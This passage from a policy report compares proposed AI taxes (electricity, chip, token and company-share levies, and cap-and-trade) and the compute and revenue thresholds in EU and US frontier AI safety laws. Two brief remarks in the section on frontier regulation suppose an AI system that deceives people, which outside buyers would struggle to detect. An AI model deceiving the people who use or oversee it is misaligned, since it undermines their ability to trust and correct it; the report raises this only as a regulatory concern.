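| Automation taxes | 4 | Employers | 1 or 3 |
| Data-centre taxes | 10 | Operators, owners and investors; cloud providers | 1 |
| Chip taxes | 2 | Data-centre operators; chip importers and exporters | 1 or 3 |
| Data taxes | 3 | Model makers, platforms and data brokers | 1 or 2 |
| AI company and product taxes | 10 | AI companies and the businesses that use their products | 2 or 3 |

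Taxes at the same level can differ greatly in their number of payers. There are far fewer data-centre operators than employers, for example.

The best choice depends on what the tax is for. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage a harmful activity by pricing it, to redistribute AI's costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. These aims can conflict. An electricity tax that led companies to use much less power would raise little money to compensate residents whose bills had risen. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to which tax to use before lawmakers had settled what they wanted to accomplish.

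### General reform and automation taxes

The broadest tax measures on Ramzanali's list, none of them specific to AI, are a value-added tax, higher taxes on corporate income, capital gains and wealth, and the repeal of a tax break for investors in certain small companies. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, whom current law taxes more lightly, revenue could fall while the economy grows.

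The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood derived a ceiling on what a government can raise from labour, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on token taxes, reproduce:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε is an elasticity that governs how the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and just under 5% when it receives 95%. A government that relied on taxing wages would eventually have to tax something else.

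Critics on both sides of American tax politics prefer general reform to a special tax on AI. According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy suggests taxing capital gains as they accrue or when they pass to heirs, and treating investment in automation about as favourably as spending on workers. The Tax Foundation, which leans centre-right, wants to shift towards taxing consumption.

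A higher corporate income tax would miss unprofitable AI companies, however. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Representative Greg Casar gives this as a reason to tax AI use instead. In Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, he argues that his tax would work even if employers laid off workers before AI companies made a profit.

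Automation taxes fall on employers. A robot tax is usually meant to tax automated work as much as human work. Other versions charge employers for layoffs or add a surcharge for each displaced worker. A charge for every layoff would be at level one, while a charge for workers replaced by AI would be at level three because it would single out some users of AI.

The narrower version would be hard to run because an official would have to decide why each job had disappeared. Irwin and colleagues rate an automation levy low on auditability and a corporation tax high. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asks what would count as one robot.

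It is also uncertain whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell extended a leading economic model of automation to test policies under both possibilities. They concluded that "any fixed policy is unacceptably fragile", whether it is a ban on data centres or a tax break for AI hardware (TaxProf Blog, *Choi & Connell*, 2026). This counts against any automation tax whose rate cannot change with events.

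### Electricity and data-centre taxes

Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise, a tax on a particular good or activity, on the energy that data centres use. She did not specify a rate, but Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* reports that larger data centres would pay more and that the money could help offset the rise in household electricity bills. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that Warren made the proposal in a *Time* article in May 2026, alongside a wealth tax and a corporate minimum tax.

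Representative Andrea Salinas's Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, introduced in August 2026, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, according to Leddy. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would pay about $8.8 million. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies that the charge would apply to 176 billion kilowatt-hours annually.

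The tax is at level one because it would cover a data centre that stores photographs or bank records as well as one that trains models. Its 1-megawatt floor exempts small server rooms but doesn't distinguish among AI developers. To tax only AI, drafters would have to divide each building's electricity use by purpose. Faivre and Cen consider this much harder than reading a meter, and ask whether electricity used for search results counts if those results later help train a model.

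Other proposals use a different tax base. Senator Ron Wyden's white paper calls for a tax on the gross receipts of US data-centre operators, meaning their revenue before costs. It would also end their access to several tax breaks, including bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment at once rather than over several years. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054 would also end bonus depreciation for data centres. It applies to businesses that control AI data centres, so it is narrower than Salinas's tax. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that Warner's version would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run.

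Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. Ohio's utility regulator instead required large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

The Ohio rule shows why the tax base should match the harm. Utilities build for the demand they expect, and residents may have to cover the cost if a data centre uses less electricity than it reserved. A tax on electricity use would encourage efficiency but wouldn't stop companies from reserving more than they need. Charging for reserved capacity would encourage them to forecast better, but give them less reason to save electricity. Either would be a poor response to a harm such as discrimination by a hiring model. Faivre and Cen doubt that any tax suits harms to people's rights.

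The usual objection to data-centre taxes is that companies will build elsewhere. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that a US tax would move investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide, and names Brazil and Mexico as popular destinations. But ITIF attributes the search for foreign sites to opposition from American policymakers in general, so these examples don't isolate the effect of taxes.

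Salinas's tax seems unlikely to move many data centres by itself. If a high-end NVIDIA H100 chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts all year, the tax would cost about $123. That is 0.4% of the chip's price, which Bornstein and Bedi (2026) put at $30,000 in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. A tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, which other researchers have proposed, would cost about $640 a year. Bornstein and Bedi object that the higher tax would encourage relocation and penalise data centres that run on clean energy.

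### Chips and computing power

Ramzanali lists two chip taxes. A tax on computer equipment would be at level one if it covered every buyer. A tariff or export fee is narrower because it applies only to chips that cross a border. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025), a reposted commentary, notes that the United States charges a 15% fee on sales of specific AI chips to China and calls this technically an export control. Viewed as a tax on the sale, paid by the exporter, the fee is at level three. It does not apply when an American data centre buys the same chips, whereas a tariff would apply to imported chips but not to those made domestically.

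Chips are only one possible base for a compute levy. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, warns that the term "compute tax" covers two different proposals, a tax on the resources that go into AI and a tax on the AI services that people buy.

A levy on every FLOP would cover both training and use. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering an average query takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP with a model of half a trillion parameters, and that OpenAI receives 2.5 billion prompts a day. Together these figures imply about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, close to the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP they expect the largest training runs to reach. So a flat levy might collect nearly as much from a year of OpenAI's queries as from one of the largest training runs. A government that wanted to discourage only large training runs would need a narrower base.

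Korinek and Lockwood argue for taxing AI services at the point of final consumption rather than taxing the investment that makes them possible. *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), Bond Case Briefs' reprint of their Brookings article, describes this distinction as central to taxing AI well. A tax on chips or data centres makes it more expensive to expand an economy's capacity, so the country may build less and later have less to consume and to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare compute taxes to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. A tax on chatbot subscriptions, by contrast, falls on consumption and leaves chips bought for research or production untaxed.

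The blogger djarid replies in *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026) that the comparison doesn't fit a tax on energy, because a company that replaced its workers with an efficient server would pay less than one with a wasteful data centre. This is true, but the tax would still raise the cost of running any server, so the reply only weakens Korinek and Lockwood's objection.

Taxing inputs also makes the final burden hard to predict. Cato Institute (2026) argues that such taxes build up at each stage of production. Suppose a data centre sells $100 of computing to an AI company, which adds $100 of its own work and sells the result. A 5% tax on each sale raises the price of computing to $105. The AI company then charges $205 plus 5%, or $215.25, so the total tax is 7.6% of the $200 of value. If the AI company owned the data centre and only the final sale were taxed, the customer would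 pay $210. The tax would therefore favour large companies that own their data centres over smaller ones that rent.

A tax on final consumption avoids this build-up, but consumers may still pay most of it. That is less of an objection if the tax is meant to replace revenue from taxes on wages, since someone has to provide that revenue. But it would contradict any promise by politicians that only AI companies will pay.

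Much of the disagreement depends on whether the government wants less AI. Albrecht accepts that a compute tax may be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise revenue while keeping the incentive to invest, so the slowdown that troubles them could benefit a government that wants more time. They also think it may become desirable in the longer term to tax the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate.

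### Token taxes

In its simplest form, a token tax covers every AI model, which puts it at level two. Irwin and colleagues define it as a surcharge on use at the point of sale. If a company bills a customer $1,000 for tokens and the rate is 10%, the company would pay the government $100. The revenue would go to the country where people use the model, even if the data centre were abroad. Moving data centres abroad would therefore be a less effective way to avoid a token tax than an electricity tax, and poorer countries without large data centres could also collect some money from AI.

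Following Korinek and Lockwood, the paper proposes taxing only final consumption and exempting sales between businesses. This limits how much the tax discourages investment, but it also exempts much of the activity that worries the tax's supporters. If a company replaced its support staff with a chatbot bought from an AI developer, its token purchases would be exempt as a business input. A general consumption tax could still apply to whatever that company sold to the public.

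Tokens are an awkward unit to tax, because the count depends on how a model splits up text and varies between languages. Irwin and colleagues would set different rates for different families of models and languages. They would also make the companies that supply the computing power check the count, in three stages:

1. The supplier tries to verify the billed tokens without seeing inside the model.
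2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use.
3. If that fails too, it carries out an audit with access to the model's internal workings.

They rate both a token tax and a FLOP tax as highly auditable, but consider the token tax a low risk to innovation and the FLOP tax a high one. These ratings are their own judgements. Each stage still has unsolved technical problems, and an audit by the computing supplier is less reassuring when that supplier owns the model.

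Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, applies a more complicated formula to a narrower group. It would cover firms that develop, sell access to or modify certain large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill tracker's summary, says that it excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Such a company would pay whichever of these two amounts is higher:

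- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes;
- 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies.

Suppose a company receives $1 billion for AI services and processes tokens worth $1.2 billion. The tax would be $24 million under the token calculation and $30 million under the revenue calculation, so the company would pay the higher amount, $30 million. The token calculation gives the higher amount only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. This could happen if a company gave away a lot of usage or sold access well below the market price, so the formula would make it harder to avoid the tax by charging less.

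The bill's 2% and 3% rates apply when unemployment is 5% or lower, and they rise as unemployment rises above that. The tax therefore wouldn't depend on AI causing mass unemployment, although the headline of Osmonbekov (2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, might suggest that it would. The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The tax would start a year after the bill became law. Its variable rate partly answers Choi and Connell's criticism of fixed policies, although unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

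All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create full-time jobs in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for training. Casar introduced the bill on August 6, 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and the House referred it to two committees. It has not had a recorded vote.

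A tax on sales is hard to apply to models that anyone can download, because a company can run one on its own machines without buying tokens. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company deploying such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This closes part of the gap, but somebody would have to prove the link to workforce costs, as under an automation tax. Irwin and colleagues list self-hosted models among the open problems for research. An electricity tax handles these models better, since they need power like any other, although a small company's machines could fall below the threshold.

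Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September 2026, shows the measurement problem more clearly. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* lists its three taxes as 5% on digital advertising revenue, 50% on excess profits, and a charge on AI usage. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they would fall on the largest technology companies, so the package sits at level three. The revenue would go into a fund that could pay for retraining displaced workers.

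The usage charge would apply to "computational processing", measured in units of 10 kilobytes of binary data. The tax columnist Andrew Leahey counts this definition among the bill's odd choices (Leahey (2026)). Ten kilobytes is about 2,500 tokens of English text, assuming roughly four characters per token. A 3-megabyte photograph would count as 300 units, even if the model did less arithmetic on it than on a hard two-line maths question. A charge based on file size would therefore be only loosely related to the computing power used or the value of the work.

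### Taxes on AI companies

Governments can base company taxes on revenue, profits or ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* uses ownership and is far more forceful than the charges above. A covered company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and each existing share would lose half its value if the company's total value stayed the same.

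The tax would also apply whenever the company later issued shares, including shares for its employees, and the company would have to give the Treasury an equal number each time. Buying back shares wouldn't reduce what it owed.

Osmonbekov describes the bill as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would put it at level five. The text names no companies and covers a much larger group. A corporation or partnership qualifies if its AI businesses have gross receipts above $200 million a year and it engages in activities related to any of these:

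- AI data centres;
- AI computing infrastructure, which includes chips, computers, storage systems and networking equipment for AI data centres;
- AI services, meaning the development, distribution or sale of a model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations;
- advanced robotics, meaning machines for commercial or industrial use that perform tasks with AI and at least partial independence from human control.

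Only the AI services category has a threshold for training compute. A company that sold $250 million of network switches to AI data centres would qualify without training a model, and so would a large maker of self-driving tractors. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* names Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as companies the bill would reach, which fits these definitions. The article also says that the $200 million test counts income from all sources, but the bill counts only receipts from the AI businesses.

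The bill would require some companies to separate their AI business from the rest, and the tax would then apply only to the separated business. Dell's shareholders, for instance, might not lose half of the whole company. The tax is still at level three, with a count that could run far beyond the three developers people usually associate with it. (A tax limited to those three would raise legal questions about singling out particular companies.)

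The shares would go into a public fund, and Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus administrative costs, on direct payments and public services. Sanders estimates that the fund could hold $7 trillion, 5% of which is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each person in the United States. The estimate uses current company valuations, and Reason objects that the tax would probably reduce them.

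A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and place its representatives on company boards. They could put goals such as public safety and worker welfare ahead of the company's financial interests, so the bill would give the government some control over AI developers as well as money. Sanders introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

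### Cap-and-trade and data-centre moratoria

A government can also limit the quantity of computing directly and let the price adjust. Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI, modelled on schemes for carbon emissions. Each company would receive allowances for a certain amount of computing, and efficient companies could sell the ones they didn't need. Bornstein and Bedi argue that this would reduce emissions and let academics and small companies profit from efficiency.

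Much depends on how the government distributes the allowances. One method, called grandfathering, multiplies a company's past use by a factor below one:

allowances = γ × past use

If γ is 0.9, a company that used 10²⁴ FLOP in the base period receives free allowances for 9 × 10²³. This limits the total, but it favours established companies. A new company with no past use would have to buy all its allowances from larger rivals, which is the opposite of what Bornstein and Bedi want for small firms.

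The other common method, benchmarking, rewards efficiency more directly:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the amount of computing that the regulator allows for each unit of output, and the assistance factor can favour companies that use clean energy. Suppose two companies each answer a billion queries, the benchmark is 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query, and the assistance factor is 1. Each company receives an allowance of 7 × 10²³ FLOP. If one uses 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query and the other uses 6 × 10¹⁴, the first is 10²³ FLOP short and can buy the 10²³ FLOP that the second has left over.

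If both companies doubled their output, however, their allowances would double too. This kind of benchmarking limits the computing used per answer but not the total. Companies have less reason to relocate because they can expand where they are, but the system only weakly limits AI as a whole. Emissions schemes usually cover only companies above a certain size, and an AI version that copied them would be at level three.

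Moratoria on data centres are blunter. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction of new data centres until lawmakers enacted protections against the dangers of AI. The ban has no end date, so it could last for years if Congress failed to agree on those protections. Its breadth depends on the definition of a data centre. A ban on all new data centres would be at level one, but Sanders's wealth fund bill defines them more narrowly, as sites used to develop or run AI models at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts that have unusually powerful server racks or liquid cooling.

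Neither version would apply to existing data centres. Their owners could replace old chips with faster ones, so computing capacity could keep growing for some time during the ban. Companies that already owned large sites would also gain an advantage over those that had yet to build. A pause on new connections to the electricity grid would be even narrower, because a developer with its own power plant could keep building.

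Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute objects that blocking data centres would push them abroad. This objection is stronger against a ban than against a small tax. A company can pay a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and stay, but under a national ban it could build new sites only abroad. Lincicome would rather end the subsidies for data centres, and he expects companies to build data centres in America without them.

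The House version of the moratorium, H.R. 9442, dates from June 24, 2026. It was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no further action. Communities across the country have also organised against individual projects and then sought outright bans or moratoria, according to NCRC's *The White House Legislative Plan for AI Falls Short on Education*.

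## Rules triggered by the size of a model or its developer

A tax on data-centre electricity applies to many businesses that have never trained a model. Laws on the safety of advanced AI are usually narrower, because legislators add a criterion such as the amount of computing used in a training run or the developer's revenue. A duty on every AI developer to report accidents would be at level two. If the legislature limits the duty to general-purpose models, then to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and then to companies with revenue above $500 million, each condition exempts some developers, and the duty moves to level three without becoming any stricter.

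The size threshold can also vary with the danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for most models but a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This was presumably because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

### The triggers now in law

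The EU's AI Act applies two tests in turn. A model must first be general-purpose, roughly meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found the limits of this test unclear and asked whether GPT-2 or GPT-3 would pass it. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models.

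Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A model above the threshold may therefore avoid the stricter duties. The European Commission can also impose them on a model below it. These duties require the developer to evaluate and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

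California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no such presumption. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model.

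Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A California Assembly committee had earlier proposed a $100 million revenue test, to spare smaller start-ups.

The test counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. A supermarket chain that trained a model of this size would enter the upper tier at once. A start-up with few customers would stay in the lower tier even if it had raised $5 billion from investors.

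Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. The act is fairly mild. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks but prescribes no particular standards, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

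New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Hochul's objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced both provisions with California's definitions. This broadened the law to include large training runs that cost $100 million or less, but narrowed it by removing the provision on distilled models.

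The amended act (S. 8828; New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of that office's costs, which amounts to a small levy on a handful of companies. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, these maximums equal 0.2% and 0.6% of that revenue. The penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so developers in the lower tier have duties but seem to face little punishment for neglecting them.

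Illinois adopted the same triggers in SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers as the main difference from the other two states' laws. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final law, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and the published safety frameworks start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because the companies they cover operate in those states and nationwide.

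Two proposals set thresholds based on a developer's spending instead of its revenue. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, keeps the 10²⁶ computing threshold and adds a minimum of $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, drop the computing threshold. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

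| Law or proposal | Computing test | Money test | What the trigger brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two |
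| The same states, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | All of the above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
| Extra duties in New York, large frontier developer | As above | As above | A disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Extra duties in Illinois, large frontier developer | As above | As above | A disclosure statement, a fee and a yearly audit from 2028 |
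| ARI | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million a year on training | Federal minimum standards and government examination |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Left open, from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants |

Few companies fall in the upper state tier. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight, so its entry on the scale would be roughly "level three, five to eight companies". Brookings also states that no current model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, but Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 did so in February 2025. If Brookings were right, the act would cover only companies that had already started a training run above that size. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can disagree about whether any model has exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.

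### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers, because neither models nor uses are good triggers. They limit the argument to unusual risks from the most advanced systems, such as deception by the system or help with biological weapons.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example against computing thresholds is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Like the larger o1, it reasons at length before it answers, so some of its ability comes from computing done while it is in use. It could outperform many frontier models at coding and maths, but in their view California's vetoed SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

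A rough calculation supports them. They cite a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be mistaken. Caputo reports that leading models seem to use around 15 trillion tokens of training data. The usual rule of thumb then gives:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is slightly below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American one. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but it would have to use about ten times as much compute as the rest of training to bring the total to 10²⁶.

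It is also unclear what to count. Suppose a run needs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, crashes when it is 60% complete and restarts from a copy saved at 40%. The developer has to repeat a fifth of the run, so it uses 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all. SB 53 explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention repeated work. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several similar questions:

- Does the total include the computing that another model used to generate training data?
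- Does it include an experimental training technique that failed to improve the model?
- If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does a new model with that design come under the rule even though its own training run was small?

Each question has several reasonable answers. Two states with identically worded laws could answer differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in the other.

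Some risks also have little to do with any single model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which American regulators supervise partly according to their size. A failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

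A rule for developers would also avoid having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. A company could report at regular intervals on new capabilities in any of its systems, however it divided them into models. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new or "substantially modified" model, and leaves large developers to describe in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial.

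The state laws have nevertheless adopted part of the idea. They are triggered by a combination of a model's size and a company's revenue, but many of the duties apply to how the company runs itself, including its cybersecurity, internal governance and the models it uses only in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a mixed law like this could be a sensible intermediate step.

Their case against regulating uses rests largely on Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill against discrimination by algorithms. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs or to services such as banking, insurance and education. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include small steps leading to the final one. An employer that advertised a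 job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An employer that used a chatbot to draft the job description might conceivably have needed one too.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business in this example, although they say the bill exempted companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The point still holds for larger employers. Such a rule is at level three because its criterion is the AI system's purpose, but it might bind hundreds of thousands of companies that have never built a model.

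### Replies in favour of models and uses

Spending is hard to count too. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips, uses half of them for AI research and rents out the rest. If it assigns the research half to the year of purchase, it has spent $1.5 billion and the $1 billion rule applies. If it spreads the cost over five years, it has spent $300 million a year and the rule doesn't apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition also depends on whether a project has the "express or foreseeable aim" of reaching roughly human abilities, which a company could dispute just as it could dispute a FLOP count.

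Developers can estimate training compute in advance, and it is difficult to manipulate, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Spending is less closely tied to the danger than compute is. A $1 billion threshold would cover a wasteful developer with mediocre models and miss an efficient one with excellent models. A developer that cut its research budget to $900 million would no longer be covered, even while millions of people were still using its models.

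Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a spending rule could miss dangerous systems if powerful capabilities spread well beyond the leading companies. They think the rule would still be needed for the leaders, but admit they don't have a very good answer for the rest. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature similarly acknowledges that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

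Supporters of regulating uses can reply that HB 1709 was broad because of how its drafters defined a decision. A bill that covered only final decisions on loans or medical claims would bind far fewer companies, and Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that assessments might be reasonable for such decisions. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives the Take It Down Act as an example of a narrower rule. This federal law makes it a crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent, but does not regulate the software used to make the images.

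Many harms are also unrelated to a model's size. A small program that screens job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people, and no FLOP threshold near 10²⁵ would cover it. Sexton adds that some agents (systems that operate a computer on a person's behalf) run on models well behind the frontier. Maldonado would keep laws on discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data separate from frontier laws, because the former depend on how people use a system.

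Rules on use are weakest against a model that has learned to deceive people, because a hospital or a bank has little chance of detecting this in a product it bought. The developer is far better placed to look for it. The choice of trigger therefore depends a lot on the harm, and most of the disagreement between supporters of use-based and size-based rules disappears once they specify which harm they mean. It is harder to settle whether the trigger should be the size of the model or the size of the developer, because both are aimed at the same few companies.

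### More models above the same thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Sexton cites Epoch AI projections of 357 and 239 by 2030. If the forecasts are comparable, the share of models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold that also exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ would rise from about 49% to 67%, and the tenfold difference between the thresholds would matter less each year. In May 2026, Sexton listed only seven models as the frontier, one from each of seven developers.

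These forecasts count models, whereas the state laws apply to developers. If ten companies each release 20 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, there will be 200 frontier models, but the laws will still cover only ten companies. Those companies would have to publish more transparency reports, but the rule wouldn't be much more general. It would become more general if many new companies could afford training runs this large, which is likely as computing gets cheaper.

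The $100 million cost test in the final SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have limited this effect. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about 69 million hours to carry out 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that run costs $139 million, which is above the threshold. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the run would cost less than $100 million and the rules would no longer cover it. New York's amended law has no cost test, so it will keep applying to runs of this size however cheap they become.

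The effect of the revenue test also changes over time, though more slowly. At 3% inflation, $500 million in ten years will buy what $372 million buys today, so somewhat smaller companies will enter the upper tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect company-based triggers to need updating much less often than model-based ones, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their technology.

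Better training methods have the opposite effect, letting capable models stay below the threshold. If they halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 by one that took 1.25 × 10²⁵. The newer model would still exceed the EU's threshold but would be far below the American one. Distillation adds to this effect, because a developer can pass on much of a large model's ability to a small one with a fraction of the computing.

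Computation at the time of use, as in o1-mini, could widen the gap further. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a claim by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that letting a model reason before it answers is like a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Brown is a company researcher describing his own field, and the gain surely varies by task. But even a tenfold gain would let a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁶ on some problems.

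Caputo explains that training thresholds looked attractive partly because large runs needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators could track. Researchers had also found regular relationships between a model's inputs and its performance, so a government could roughly predict what a bigger run would produce. Caputo was writing in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and acknowledged disagreement about whether scaling up training was reaching its limits. If models' abilities came to depend more on other techniques, Caputo expects many more companies could build frontier models. That would weaken a $1 billion spending trigger as well as a FLOP threshold.

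### Fixed, relative and capability-based triggers

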